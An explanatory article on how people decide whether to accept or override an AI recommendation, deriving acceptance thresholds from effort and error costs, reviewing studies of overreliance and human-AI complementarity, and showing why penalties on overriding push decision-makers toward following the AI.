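# How people decide whether to accept or override an AI recommendation, and why overriding is costlier than accepting

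## The choice a person faces when an AI gives a label and a confidence

In AI-advised decision making, an AI system recommends an answer and a person makes the final decision. Hospitals, lenders and courts use it, in some cases because the law may not let a machine decide alone. Researchers have run many experiments on how well people choose between accepting and overriding the recommendation. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports that the most common error in those experiments is accepting a wrong recommendation. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people are often trading some accuracy for less effort. Accepting takes a click, so a person who accepts a little too often may be saving the time and attention needed to work out their own answer. Other researchers blame bias or misplaced trust.

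A clerk might sort incident reports into twenty categories. Each report is a few lines of text describing, for example, a worker slipping on a wet floor or a pallet coming off a forklift. Beside the text, the screen shows the category an AI system proposes and its confidence as a percentage. The clerk submits one category and moves on to the next report.

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) does similar work when it turns employers' written accounts of workplace injuries into standard codes for details such as occupation and part of the body. People assigned all the codes before survey year 2014, but by 2021–22 a machine-learning model assigned about 92% of them, according to BLS's *Automated Coding of Injury and Illness Data*. BLS uses the model's code whenever the model's confidence exceeds a threshold set in advance for all reports, whereas the clerk has to decide for each report whether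 the machine is confident enough.

The bureau has also looked at the clerk's version of the job. *Note to Reviewer* (Kaplan, 2021) describes a planned online study in which some participants would pick a job title while seeing the computer's suggestions, each with a probability. It also cites low accuracy figures for human coders, 54% to 82%, on a scheme with thousands of codes. A clerk with only twenty categories can plausibly do better, so suppose this one is right on nine reports in ten when working alone.

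### Accept, check or solve

The recommendation consists of a label, the category the AI proposes, and a confidence, *p*, the probability the AI gives that the label is right. A typical classifier computes a probability for each of the twenty categories but displays only the largest. If a report is marked "fall, 80%", the other 20% is spread over nineteen categories whose probabilities the clerk never sees.

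Confidence is calibrated when it matches how often the labels are right, so 80% of the labels shown with 80% confidence are correct. Checking this requires many reports with known answers. Calibration is different from accuracy. A system that is right 60% of the time and shows 60% confidence on every report is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the clerk decide which labels to doubt.

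Before choosing a category, the clerk has to decide how to handle the report, a choice researchers call the meta-decision. The clerk can accept the AI's label, which means submitting it without examining the report. Another option is to solve the report, which means working out the category independently, whatever the AI proposed. The clerk can also check the label for errors, which takes less effort than solving. Some papers call this inspecting or verifying. A clerk who checks "fall" only has to read the report for somebody falling. If nobody falls, the label is probably wrong, and the clerk still has nineteen categories to go through.

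Checking an answer is easier than finding one, but how much easier varies a lot from task to task. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives the example of a maze, where finding a way out takes a long search but checking a path the AI has drawn takes a moment.

Comparing these options requires a common unit. In *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020) score a correct final answer as 1 and a wrong one as −β, where β is the error cost. They also subtract λ, the effort cost, whenever the person solves the problem. If β is 3 and λ is 0.5 for the clerk, misfiling a report does three times as much harm as filing it correctly does good, and solving uses up half the value of a correct answer.

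| | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | 1 | −3 |
| Solve | 0.5 | −3.5 |

The expected utility of an option is its average payoff, with each result weighted by its probability. If a report is marked 80% and that confidence is calibrated, accepting yields 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−3) = 0.2. For a clerk who is right 90% of the time, solving yields 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × (−3.5) = 0.1. Accepting therefore has the higher expected utility, even though the clerk's own answer is more likely to be right.

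### Solving is a way of working, overriding is a result

Overriding means submitting a final answer that differs from the AI's label. It is different from solving, because a clerk can solve a report from scratch and arrive at the category the AI proposed. The literature often treats the two as the same. In a figure caption, for example, Bansal and colleagues describe the human as either accepting or overriding a recommendation, then write, "The Solve meta-decision is costlier than Accept."

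A clerk who solves each report independently will usually end up agreeing with the AI. Suppose the clerk is right 90% of the time, makes mistakes unrelated to the AI's, and solves 100 reports that the AI has labeled with 80% confidence. If 80 of the labels are right, the clerk reaches the same answer on 72 of them and wrongly replaces the other 8. Of the 20 wrong labels, the clerk corrects 18 and gets 2 wrong, most likely by choosing another wrong category. The clerk has then solved all 100 reports and overridden the AI about 28 times. An office that stores only the AI's label and the final answer would count the remaining 72 as acceptances, and could not distinguish them from labels the clerk accepted without solving the report.

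A person can also override a label without fully working out the right one. A clerk who sees "vehicle collision" on a report about a paper cut can reject the label at a glance, or replace it with another category on a hunch.

*When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that recorded participants' choice to follow the AI or solve the task themselves separately from their final answer. The 180 participants sorted distorted photographs into sixteen classes. For each photograph, they could follow the AI's label or solve it themselves on a second screen, which no longer showed the label. In the group that earned nothing extra for solving, participants chose to solve and then submitted the AI's label at a rate of 17.3%. The rate was 45.4% in a group that earned a flat bonus for each image they solved correctly, and some participants wrote that they had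 solved just to collect the money. Agreement after solving can therefore mean that a person thought about the image and agreed with the AI, or that they remembered the label and copied it. In the group without a bonus, the first explanation is more likely, since copying the label on the second screen only wasted time.

### Four outcomes and two meanings of overreliance

The AI's label is right or wrong, and the clerk's final answer either matches it or doesn't. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) uses recent names for the four combinations, shown here with the older terms in brackets.

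| | Clerk submits the AI's label | Clerk submits another category |
|---|---|---|
| Label right | Correct adherence | Detrimental overriding (underreliance) |
| Label wrong | Detrimental adherence (overreliance) | Corrective overriding |

Keeping four boxes is useful because people can accept an AI's advice more often without getting better at telling when it is right. Mishra and colleagues had 240 participants judge used-car prices with an AI that combined photographs and technical specifications. Some participants also saw the AI's separate assessment of each source. These participants accepted the AI's advice more often when the two assessments agreed, even though the researchers had arranged for the AI to be right 75% of the time regardless of agreement. Both correct adherence (following right advice) and detrimental adherence (following wrong advice) rose. *A Decision Theoretic Framework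 for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines reliance as the probability that a person follows the recommendation, and treats the ability to tell one case from another separately.

The term "corrective" is slightly misleading when there are more than two categories, because a clerk can reject a wrong label and submit another wrong one. Fok and Weld give an extreme example in which two imaginary people, Avery and Blake, sort images into a thousand classes with an AI that is right 10% of the time. Both always know when the AI is right, and they label the remaining images themselves. Avery's accuracy rises from 80% alone to 82% with the AI, and Blake's rises from 50% to 55%. By the table above, both rely on the AI almost flawlessly, even though Blake still gets 45% of the images wrong.

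Their larger complaint is that a person's grade in the table depends on luck. If the AI recommends approving two identical loan applications and one borrower later defaults, accepting was appropriate in one case and overreliance in the other, though no one could have told the two apart. Fok and Weld call this outcome-graded reliance. They prefer strategy-graded reliance, under which a person should accept when the AI is more likely than the person to be right, and accepting when it is less likely is overreliance. Holstein and colleagues use "overreliance" in this second sense, to mean following the AI when one's own judgement would have done better.

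The two meanings of overreliance can give very different counts for the same behaviour. Suppose the clerk accepts a hundred labels marked 80%. By outcome, 20 of these acceptances are overreliance because the label was wrong. By strategy, all 100 are, because the clerk would have been right 90% of the time. If the clerk instead accepts a hundred labels marked 95%, five acceptances are overreliance by outcome and none are by strategy. Similarly, underreliance by outcome means rejecting a correct label, while underreliance by strategy means rejecting an AI that was more likely than the clerk to be right.

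The strategy-graded meaning seems fairer to the clerk, but it is harder to measure. Anyone with the correct answers can count the wrong labels that people accepted. To count strategy-graded overreliance, a researcher has to know how accurate a person would have been on a case that the person never worked out. Holstein and colleagues estimated this from how much six earlier annotators had disagreed about each image. The strategy-graded definition also compares only accuracy and leaves out effort. By that definition, the clerk who accepts at 80% overrelies every time, even though accepting has the higher expected utility.

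Other studies avoid the problem by asking people for an answer before the AI's label appears and again afterwards. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compares the resulting sets of terms, which conflict. A person who starts out wrong and switches to the AI's correct answer shows appropriate reliance in one scheme and "beneficial over-reliance" in another. The clerk's decisions can't be classified this way because the clerk sees the label from the start and has no first answer on record.

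### Where the model comes from

The thought that people weigh effort against accuracy is a good deal older than AI advice. In 1976 the psychologists Lee Roy Beach and Terence Mitchell asked why people so often decide by methods they know to be second-best. Their answer was that people choose a method of deciding by its expected gain minus what it costs to use. Christensen-Szalanski and Beach (1977), in *A Mechanism for Decision Strategy Selection and Some Implications*, wrote this down as a formula. If a strategy leads to the correct decision with probability *P*, its net gain is

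*P* × (utility of a correct decision) + (1 − *P*) × (utility of an incorrect one) − (cost of using the strategy).

With the clerk's numbers for solving, this gives 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−3) − 0.5 = 0.1, the same figure as before. They concluded from the formula that someone who earns $1,000 for a correct decision and nothing otherwise has more reason to use a careful method than someone with a $500 salary and a $500 bonus for being correct, because a correct decision adds only $500 to the second person's pay. They also concluded that tiredness makes every method take more effort and pushes people towards cruder ones.

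Christensen-Szalanski and Beach assumed that more accurate methods generally take more effort. They briefly considered the opposite case, in which a simple method is also the accurate one, and offered judging art by first impression as a possible example. A confident, calibrated AI label puts the clerk in roughly that position, because the clerk can get good accuracy with almost no effort by accepting it.

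Johnson and Payne (1985), in *Effort and Accuracy in Choice*, later measured the effort required by several rules for choosing between gambles. They simulated each rule as a series of small mental steps, such as reading a value or comparing two, and counted the steps. Some shortcuts came close to the accuracy of the full calculation with far fewer steps, though which shortcut did well depended heavily on the problem. Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1986), in *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making*, added time limits and found that several shortcuts then beat the full calculation. They also tracked how people gathered information and found that people adapted in much the same direction as the simulation. Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1993) called this line of research *Deciding how to decide*, a name that also fits the clerk's meta-decision.

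Todd and Benbasat (1991) studied computer decision aids in *An Experimental Investigation of the Impact of Computer Based Decision Aids*. In three experiments, they gave people software that made some ways of deciding easier than others, and people shifted towards the ways that saved them effort. Todd and Benbasat concluded that we can't assume people use such tools only to decide better.

Bansal and colleagues posted their paper in 2020 and published it in 2021. They were mainly interested in how to train an AI. If a person will solve the low-confidence cases anyway, the AI's accuracy on those cases is wasted, and a system that is slightly less accurate overall may make a better partner as long as it is more dependable where people accept its labels. To calculate this they needed a description of what the person does. They tested the idea on datasets, without human participants, so the person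 appears in the paper only as a set of five assumptions:

1. There are two options, accept and solve. A clerk who solves ignores the AI's label completely, and checking does not feature at all.
2. Errors are costly. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one loses β, which is at least 1.
3. Solving costs more than accepting. The model sets the cost of accepting at zero and that of solving at λ, since only the difference between them affects the choice.
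4. The person is equally accurate on all cases. The clerk's 90%, written *a*, applies to the plainest report and the most baffling one alike.
5. The person is rational and believes the confidence shown. The clerk takes 80% to mean a true 80% chance of being right, and picks whichever option has the higher expected utility.

Under these assumptions, the clerk's policy is a single confidence threshold. The clerk accepts the AI's label if its confidence is at or above the threshold, and otherwise solves the task themselves.

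## The confidence at which accepting becomes the better choice

The threshold comes out of the payoff table with a few lines of algebra. With letters in place of the clerk's numbers, the table that Bansal and colleagues use looks like this:

| | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | 1 | −β |
| Solve | 1 − λ | −β − λ |

If the AI's confidence *p* is calibrated, the expected utility of accepting its label is

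*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × (−β) = (1 + β)*p* − β.

For a clerk with accuracy *a*, the expected utility of solving is

*a* × (1 − λ) + (1 − *a*) × (−β − λ) = (1 + β)*a* − β − λ.

Accepting is at least as good as solving when

(1 + β)*p* − β ≥ (1 + β)*a* − β − λ.

The −β on each side cancels, and dividing what remains by 1 + β gives

*p* ≥ *a* − λ/(1 + β).

The right-hand side is the acceptance threshold. The 1 + β in it is the difference in value between a right answer, worth 1, and a wrong one, worth −β. For the clerk that difference is 4, so each percentage point of accuracy is worth 0.04. Solving lowers the payoff by 0.5, the value of 12.5 percentage points, so the clerk's threshold is 0.9 − 0.125 = 0.775. At that confidence, accepting yields 4 × 0.775 − 3 = 0.1, the same as solving.

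The clerk accepts labels marked above 90% because the AI is then more likely than the clerk to be right, and accepting takes no effort. The clerk also accepts labels marked between 77.5% and 90%, even though the clerk's own answer would be more likely to be right.

### The accuracy a rational clerk gives up

Accepting a label in that band lowers the chance of a correct answer by *a* − *p*. Because the clerk never accepts below the threshold, this drop is at most λ/(1 + β), or 12.5 percentage points, on any report. If the clerk accepts the labels on a hundred reports marked 80% instead of solving them, the clerk makes ten more mistakes. Those mistakes reduce utility by 40 units, but accepting saves 50 units of effort.

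Across a whole day's work the loss is usually much smaller, because many labels fall outside the band. Suppose the AI marks 60 reports at 95%, 20 at 80% and 20 at 60%. The clerk could handle the hundred reports in several ways:

| Policy | Reports solved | Right answers | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve everything | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Accept everything | 0 | 85 | 40 |
| Accept at 90% or above | 40 | 93 | 52 |
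| Accept at 77.5% or above | 20 | 91 | 54 |

The threshold policy has the highest utility. A clerk who follows it also gets one more report right than they would alone, so they could truthfully tell the office that the AI has improved accuracy. But a clerk who cared only about accuracy would accept only at 90% or above, and would get two more reports right than the clerk following the threshold policy.

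Accuracy can fall if the mix of labels is less favorable. If every label came marked 80%, the clerk would accept them all. The office's accuracy would drop from 90% to 80% after it installed the AI, but the clerk's utility per report would double from 0.1 to 0.2. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a more general model, in which a person sees the AI's advice and then chooses how much more information to gather at a cost. In that model, advice can make the person's final decision worse even when they respond to it optimally. Whether the clerk has done anything wrong is a separate question that depends on who bears the consequences of the mistakes.

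### How the threshold moves

Changing one of the clerk's numbers at a time gives a feel for the formula.

| Change from *a* = 0.9, λ = 0.5, β = 3 | Acceptance threshold |
|---|---|
| None | 0.775 |
| *a* falls to 0.8 | 0.675 |
| *a* rises to 1 | 0.875 |
| λ falls to 0.25 | 0.838 |
| λ rises to 1 | 0.65 |
| β falls to 1 | 0.65 |
| β rises to 9 | 0.85 |

The threshold rises or falls by the same amount as the person's own accuracy. Halving the effort λ halves the gap between the threshold and the clerk's own accuracy. Increases in the error cost β have less and less effect as it grows. Bansal and colleagues mostly consider a person who never errs (*a* = 1) and for whom the effort of solving the task is λ = 0.5. That person's threshold is 0.75 when β = 1, 0.875 when β = 3 and about 0.92 when β = 5.

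The threshold also depends on the reward for a right answer, an effect hidden by fixing the reward at 1. Holstein and colleagues call this reward γ and get a threshold of *a* − λ/(γ + β). If the clerk's office doubled both the reward and the penalty while reports took the same effort, the gap between *a* and the threshold would shrink from 12.5 points to 6.25. Holstein and colleagues describe this gap as a misalignment built into the incentives, since it affects even a rational person with perfect information, and note that it disappears only when λ = 0.

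When λ = 0, the rule is to accept whenever *p* ≥ *a*. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) analyses this case for a person with the same well-calibrated confidence in every answer. That person's best policy is to switch to the AI when its accuracy reaches their own.

The clerk's threshold also approaches 0.9 as β, the penalty for an error, grows. It is 0.895 at β = 99 and never passes 0.9. In this model, high stakes only make effort negligible, so a clerk who is right 90% of the time should still accept a label marked 91%, however serious a mistake would be. The intuition that a careful person should look at the case anyway probably rests on something the model leaves out. The person in the model ignores the label once they start solving, whereas someone who checks the label against the report instead of solving from scratch can combine the AI's judgment with their own and do better than either alone.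 Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that real users will often combine the AI's inferences with their own assessments.

At the other extreme, a person may never solve a case themselves. With twenty categories, the AI's top label has a confidence of at least 5%, and the clerk would accept every label once λ reached 3.4. With only two categories, the top label has a confidence of at least 50%, so a much smaller λ is enough for a person to accept every label. Someone with *a* = 0.8, λ = 0.5 and β = 1 has a threshold of 0.55 and solves only the cases where the AI's confidence is between 50% and 55%.

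*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) describes a similar formula from machine learning, Chow's rule (1970), for a classifier that may decline to answer. Declining carries a penalty of *c* and a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1, so the classifier should answer only if its top probability is above 1 − *c*. This is the same as the acceptance threshold for a person who is always right, with *c* = λ/(1 + β). Chow's classifier decides when to hand over a case, whereas the clerk decides when to take one over. In both settings, the decision depends only on which side of the threshold the probability falls. If *c* = 0.2, for example, probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision because both are above 0.8.

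### Hard reports and easy ones

The formula also works when the clerk's accuracy varies from report to report, as any real clerk's does. Each report then has its own *a* and λ, and so its own threshold. In machine learning, *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) likewise states Chow's rule with a cost that varies from case to case.

On a hard report, such as a rambling account in which a worker may have slipped, been struck or fainted, the clerk might have a 70% chance of being right and find the work twice as tiring as usual, so *a* = 0.7 and λ = 1. The threshold drops to 0.7 − 1/4 = 0.45. On an easy report, with *a* = 0.98 and λ = 0.1, it is 0.955. A rational clerk therefore accepts a label marked 50% on the hard report but works out the easy one themselves even if its label is marked 90%, which would seem unreasonable to a supervisor who saw only the confidence figures.

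The clerk can now give up at most 25 points of accuracy on the hard report, twice the earlier figure. Accepting at 50% has an expected utility of −1 and solving has −1.2, so the clerk is choosing the smaller of two expected losses. Setting the report aside without any loss would be better than either, but the model doesn't include this option.

Low accuracy and high effort don't always occur together. A five-page report in clear English is tiring to read but easy enough to classify, while a report that says only "hurt at work" is quick to read, but the clerk has to guess how to classify it. With *a* = 0.5 and λ = 0.2, the second report also has a threshold of 0.45. A long search and a low chance of success are different reasons to accept the AI's label, and they can lower the threshold by the same amount.

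Some evidence suggests that people rely on AI more when they are less confident in their own answer. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examines 206 trials in which a participant's first answer differed from the AI's. Participants switched to the AI's answer 81.8% of the time at the lowest of five confidence levels and 35.9% of the time at the highest. The analysis was exploratory and covered only 27 people. Participants had also already spent the effort of working out an answer, so a low *a* was the only remaining reason to switch.

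A low threshold on hard cases can be harmful because the AI is often less accurate on the same cases that people find hard. Mahmood, Lu and Yin (2024), in *Designing Behavior-Aware AI to Improve the Human-AI Team Performance*, used photographs of everyday objects and of dog breeds. Unaided people were right on 86% of the objects and 46% of the dogs, while a conventionally trained AI was right on 86% and 61%. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, found that the errors of people and language models were positively correlated on forecasting and social-science questions. Telling the model to concentrate on factors that others might have missed weakened the correlation but did not reliably remove it. They also prove that, even when a person is unsure how good the AI is, there is a way of using it that is guaranteed to help if the person's errors and the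 AI's are negatively correlated. As the correlation becomes more positive, the AI has to be better, or the person worse, before any such guarantee exists.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the clerk's situation because it reports how people did on the questions where an AI, OpenAI's small model GPT-5-mini, was least confident. The questions ranged from reading comprehension to spotting deception. Over all the questions, individuals working unaided were right 43.5% of the time and a majority vote was right 49.9% of the time. On the AI's low-confidence questions, unaided accuracy was 28.4%. Part of that drop comes from the choice of questions, since Xu and colleagues took a double share from BIG-Bench, a set that people found hard throughout. But the AI still scored 37.7% on the low-confidence questions, so on average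 a person would have done better to accept its answer even on these, and even if solving them had taken no time or effort. Questions on which the AI was wrong and people were right made up only 8.9% of the total.

But the overlap between human and AI errors is far from complete. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.41 between the errors of people and an AI model, against 0.60 between two AI models. Groups of three people and the AI had similar accuracy, 62.5% and 65.3%, but someone who always knew which to believe would have scored over ten points higher than either. *RIDE* (2025) finds a correlation of −0.52 between how hard people rate a mathematics problem and how often language models solve it. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) finds no reliable link between the short written answers that human markers disagree about and the ones that language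 models mark badly.

How much the shared weakness matters depends on whether the AI's displayed confidence reflects it. If the AI also does poorly on the rambling report and shows 40% confidence, the clerk solves it, as the formula recommends. The risk arises when the AI is likely to be wrong but still displays 80%. The clerk would accept that label on a hard report, where the threshold is 45%, but not on an easy one, where it is 95.5%.

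### Training an AI around the threshold

Bansal and colleagues derived the threshold to train classifiers with it. The usual training objective, log-loss, favours putting high probability on the right answer in every case. They instead used the expected utility of the classifier and a rational person working together. With *a* = 1, λ = 0.5 and β = 1, any case on which the classifier's confidence is below 75% scores 0.5, because the person will solve it correctly and 0.5 is deducted for the effort. A newly initialised classifier has low confidence on almost every case, so small adjustments made no difference to its score and training stalled. Bansal and colleagues solved this by starting from a classifier they had already trained for accuracy.

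They used six datasets, each with two possible answers. Two were artificial: Moons, a standard test problem, and Scenario1, which they built to show the effect. The others covered German credit applications, credit risk (Fico), reoffending (recidivism) and deaths in hospital (MIMIC). They measured the results in two ways. Empirical utility is the average payoff that the simulated person would actually collect. Expected utility replaces the payoff on accepted cases with a score based on the probability the classifier gave to the true answer. These are the results for the simpler of their two kinds of model, a linear classifier, before and after retraining for teamwork:

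| Dataset | AI accuracy | Expected utility | Empirical utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario1 | 0.858 → 0.693 | 0.524 → 0.626 | 0.593 → 0.654 |
| MIMIC | 0.881 → 0.877 | 0.694 → 0.760 | 0.800 → 0.765 |
| Fico | 0.729 → 0.482 | 0.487 → 0.500 | 0.575 → 0.500 |
| Recidivism | 0.669 → 0.499 | 0.485 → 0.500 | 0.520 → 0.500 |

(The paper's running text puts the new expected utility on Scenario1 at 0.606, but its results tables consistently show a gain of 0.102, which makes it 0.626.)

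Retraining worked as hoped on Scenario1. The retrained classifier was much less accurate overall, but it raised both expected utility and the payoff the person would actually receive, because it lost accuracy on cases the person would solve anyway and made more high-confidence predictions elsewhere. On MIMIC, the retrained classifier lost almost no accuracy and expected utility rose, but the payoff the person would actually receive fell.

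On the Fico and recidivism datasets, the classifier learned to give low confidence on every case. Its accuracy fell to roughly that of a coin toss, and the person solved every case, for a utility of exactly 0.5. The original classifiers had scored slightly below 0.5 on expected utility, so by that measure this was an improvement. On empirical utility, however, they scored 0.575 and 0.520, so a person would have been better off with them than alone. Bansal and colleagues take these as cases where a reasonably accurate AI leaves people worse off than no AI, and they ask whether anyone should deploy such a system, but the empirical results don't support that reading.

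The experiment tested the linear classifier and a small neural network, giving twelve combinations of model and dataset. Expected utility rose in ten of them, but empirical utility rose in only three, all of which used artificial data. On the four real datasets, empirical utility fell with both models.

To check whether the training procedure had got stuck on a poor solution, Bansal and colleagues cut each dataset to two features and searched exhaustively for the best linear classifier. Expected utility now rose on all six datasets, but empirical utility still fell on five. They conclude that this is an instance of a known problem in machine learning, in which improving one measure of performance fails to improve another.

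The arithmetic suggests a more specific cause, which is that the expected measure rewards overconfidence on accepted cases. Suppose a classifier gives four calibrated labels at 75% confidence, right at the threshold. Accepting them brings three right answers and one wrong one, an average payoff of 0.5, the same as solving. The expected measure scores each right label at 2 × 0.75 − 1 = 0.5 and the wrong one at 2 × 0.25 − 1 = −0.5, which averages only 0.25. If the classifier displayed 100% on the same four labels, the average score would rise to 0.5. Bansal and colleagues describe the measure as one that encourages calibration, but here it scores calibrated labels lower than overconfident ones. On MIMIC, the two measures were 0.106 apart before retraining and 0.005 apart afterwards, as one would expect if most accepted labels had moved close to 100%. A person who believed such labels would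 accept some when they should have solved the case themselves, and empirical utility would fall.

Varying the person's accuracy and the stakes mostly had the effects one would expect from the threshold, at least on the expected measure. When human accuracy fell from 100% to 80%, the threshold dropped from 0.75 to 0.55 and the gain from retraining on Fico grew from 0.013 to 0.133, since the person now accepted more labels. When β rose from 1 to 5, the gain on MIMIC fell from 0.066 to zero. On German credit, however, the gain rose from zero to 0.118, so the pattern doesn't always hold.

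Mahmood and colleagues tested the training idea on real people instead of simulated users, with a different rule for when a person accepts. In their model, people follow the AI when confidence in their own judgement falls below some level, however confident the AI is, so training should focus on the images that people are unsure about. They estimated how unsure people were about each image from how much participants in a pilot study agreed on it. Then 130 participants sorted pictures of objects and dogs with help from either a standard AI or the retrained one.

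The retrained AI was less accurate than the standard one on the images in the experiment (67% against 73%), but the people it advised were right 75% of the time, compared with 68% for those who had the standard AI. Most of the improvement came from the images of dogs, where the AI's accuracy rose from 61% to 71% and the participants' from 55% to 64%. The retrained AI was far worse on the objects, but people managed to ignore its bad advice. This result supports Bansal and colleagues' central claim much better than their own experiments do. However, Mahmood and colleagues deliberately weakened the AI by stopping its training early, at about human accuracy, because a fully trained classifier would have left people little to contribute.

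*Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (Amin, Yin and Khanna, 2026), a follow-up from the same university, again uses simulated users, but these follow the AI less readily and trust it less if it often contradicts them on cases where they feel sure. Amin and colleagues therefore trained one model to agree with people on those cases and another to be right on the rest, and showed users the recommendation of whichever model was more confident. Each model alone was right about 61% of the time, but switching between them gave advice that was right 82.6% of the time. The simulated users who received this advice were right 75.1% of the time, compared with 69.1% with a standard AI. They were still 7.5 percentage points less accurate than the advice because they kept overriding it when they felt sure.

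## Why overriding usually costs more than accepting

In the threshold formula, the effort λ is the only added cost of solving instead of accepting. Many workplaces add costs that fall only on people who override. A clerk may have to type a reason or ask a supervisor to approve the change. If the override later proves wrong, the clerk may face an audit or a complaint, or regret the mistake more than one the AI made.

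| Cost | When the clerk pays it | Symbol |
|---|---|---|
| Working out an answer | On every report the clerk solves, whatever the result | λ |
| Recording, justifying or escalating an override | On every override, right or wrong | *k* |
| Blame, audit, liability or regret | Only on an override that proves wrong | δ |

A clerk may accept a label to avoid the effort of reading the report. Once they have worked out their own answer, avoiding that effort is no longer a reason to accept the label, but avoiding the paperwork and blame that come with overriding it still is.

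Suppose the clerk has solved a report, disagrees with the AI, and now gives their own answer a probability *q* of being right and the AI's label a probability *r*. This *r* can be far below the confidence shown on the screen, because the clerk has since read the report. If explaining an override lowers the clerk's payoff by 0.2, the value of five percentage points of accuracy, their own answer must be at least five percentage points more likely to be right than the AI's for overriding to be worthwhile. In general, the clerk should override when *q* ≥ *r* + *k*/(1 + β).

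### A penalty for wrong overrides

The penalty δ takes a little more algebra because the clerk pays it only some of the time. Submitting the AI's label is worth (1 + β)*r* − β, as in the earlier formula for accepting, and overriding it has an expected utility of

*q* × 1 + (1 − *q*) × (−β − δ) = (1 + β + δ)*q* − β − δ.

Leaving paperwork aside, overriding is at least as good when

*q* ≥ (*r*(1 + β) + δ)/(1 + β + δ).

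Without a penalty, this reduces to *q* ≥ *r*, and the clerk submits whichever answer is more likely to be right. Now let δ = 2, so that a wrong override is worth −5 to the clerk and a wrong acceptance is worth −3. The AI has labeled a report "fall". After reading it, the clerk thinks "struck by object" is 50% likely, "fall" is 40% likely, and something else is 10% likely. The threshold for overriding is (0.4 × 4 + 2)/6 = 0.6, which is above 50%, so the clerk submits "fall". To the clerk, overriding is worth −2 and accepting is worth −1.4. If the office cares only about the filing, overriding is worth −1 to it and accepting is worth −1.4, so it would have preferred the override.

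In this example, the clerk thinks "fall" is 40% likely, so they can be at most 60% confident in another label, which is just enough to override. A clerk facing this penalty will never override a label they consider more than 40% likely, whereas without the penalty the limit would be 50%.

Even when the clerk is certain that the AI is wrong (*r* = 0), the bar for overriding is one third. If their best guess among the other nineteen categories has a 30% chance of being right, they do better to submit a label they know is wrong (−3) than to guess (−3.2). The penalty δ never deters a clerk who is sure of their own answer, because they don't expect to incur it, but paperwork can if *k* is greater than 4.

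A clerk who expects the penalty also has less reason to solve reports. If the clerk solved all hundred reports marked 80% in the earlier example, they would override about 28 labels and be wrong on 10 of those. With δ = 2, the 10 mistakes would reduce total utility by an extra 20 units, or 0.2 per report. This lowers the expected utility of solving from 0.1 to −0.1 and the acceptance threshold from 0.775 to about 0.725. If δ were above 4, the clerk would do better to accept the AI's label in all 28 disagreements, and reading the reports would be wasted effort.

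### When a recommendation changes the cost of a mistake

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) built a model around this kind of penalty in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*. Their main example is a judge who decides whether to jail a defendant before trial (the "safe" option) or release them (the "risky" one). An algorithm recommends one or the other, and the judge may have information about the defendant that the algorithm lacks.

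Correct decisions cost nothing. Jailing someone who would have behaved costs *c*_I, and releasing someone who then commits a crime or misses court costs *c*_II. McLaughlin and Spiess assume that the judge also feels an extra loss, Δ_I or Δ_II, after making a mistake against the algorithm's recommendation. Here are the losses with *c*_I = 1, *c*_II = 3 and both extra losses set to 1:

| Mistake | Loss to society | Loss to the judge after a "jail" recommendation | Loss to the judge after a "release" recommendation |
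|---|---|---|---|
| Jailing someone who would have behaved | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Releasing someone who offends or misses court | 3 | 4 | 3 |

Let *P* be the judge's estimate of the chance that the defendant will offend or miss court. For society, releasing has an expected loss of 3*P* and jailing has an expected loss of 1 − *P*, so the judge should release when *P* is at most 0.25. The extra losses move that cutoff:

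| | Release if *P* is at most | With these numbers |
|---|---|---|
| No extra loss | *c*_I/(*c*_I + *c*_II) | 0.25 |
| After a "jail" (safe) recommendation | *c*_I/(*c*_I + *c*_II + Δ_II) | 0.20 |
| After a "release" (risky) recommendation | (*c*_I + Δ_I)/(*c*_I + *c*_II + Δ_I) | 0.40 |

The recommendation also gives the judge information, but *P* already reflects it. The moving cutoff is a separate effect, and it only does harm. For a defendant with *P* = 0.22, society's expected loss is 0.66 from release and 0.78 from jail. After a "jail" recommendation, the judge's own expected loss from release is 0.88, so the judge jails the defendant despite believing that release would be better.

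McLaughlin and Spiess prove that larger extra losses make people follow recommendations at least as often and make society's expected loss at least as high. If the extra losses are large and the judge knows much more than the algorithm, giving a recommendation can be worse than giving none. They also find that a flat cost on every deviation, like *k*, moves the cutoffs in the same directions. With a flat cost, people may follow a recommendation they are certain is wrong, which McLaughlin and Spiess consider less realistic for the settings they have in mind.

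They offer two justifications for the extra losses. One is institutional. A doctor who harms a patient after overriding a recommendation can expect more scrutiny than one who followed it, and a manager can more easily explain a bad hire if the algorithm approved the candidate. These pressures are probably uneven, since an unnecessary medical test rarely leads to a lawsuit and nobody finds out how a jailed defendant would have behaved if released. If so, Δ_II should be much larger than Δ_I.

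Their other justification comes from prospect theory, a psychological theory that says people judge results against a reference point and feel losses more strongly than equal gains. If the reference point is the result of following the recommendation, a mistaken override feels like a loss, while a correct one feels like an ordinary gain. McLaughlin and Spiess show that this produces exactly the extra losses in their model. If the judge weighs losses twice as heavily as gains, Δ_I equals *c*_I and Δ_II equals *c*_II. With the numbers above, the cutoffs become 0.14 after "jail" and 0.40 after "release". A judge could therefore lean towards the algorithm even if no one else reviewed the decision.

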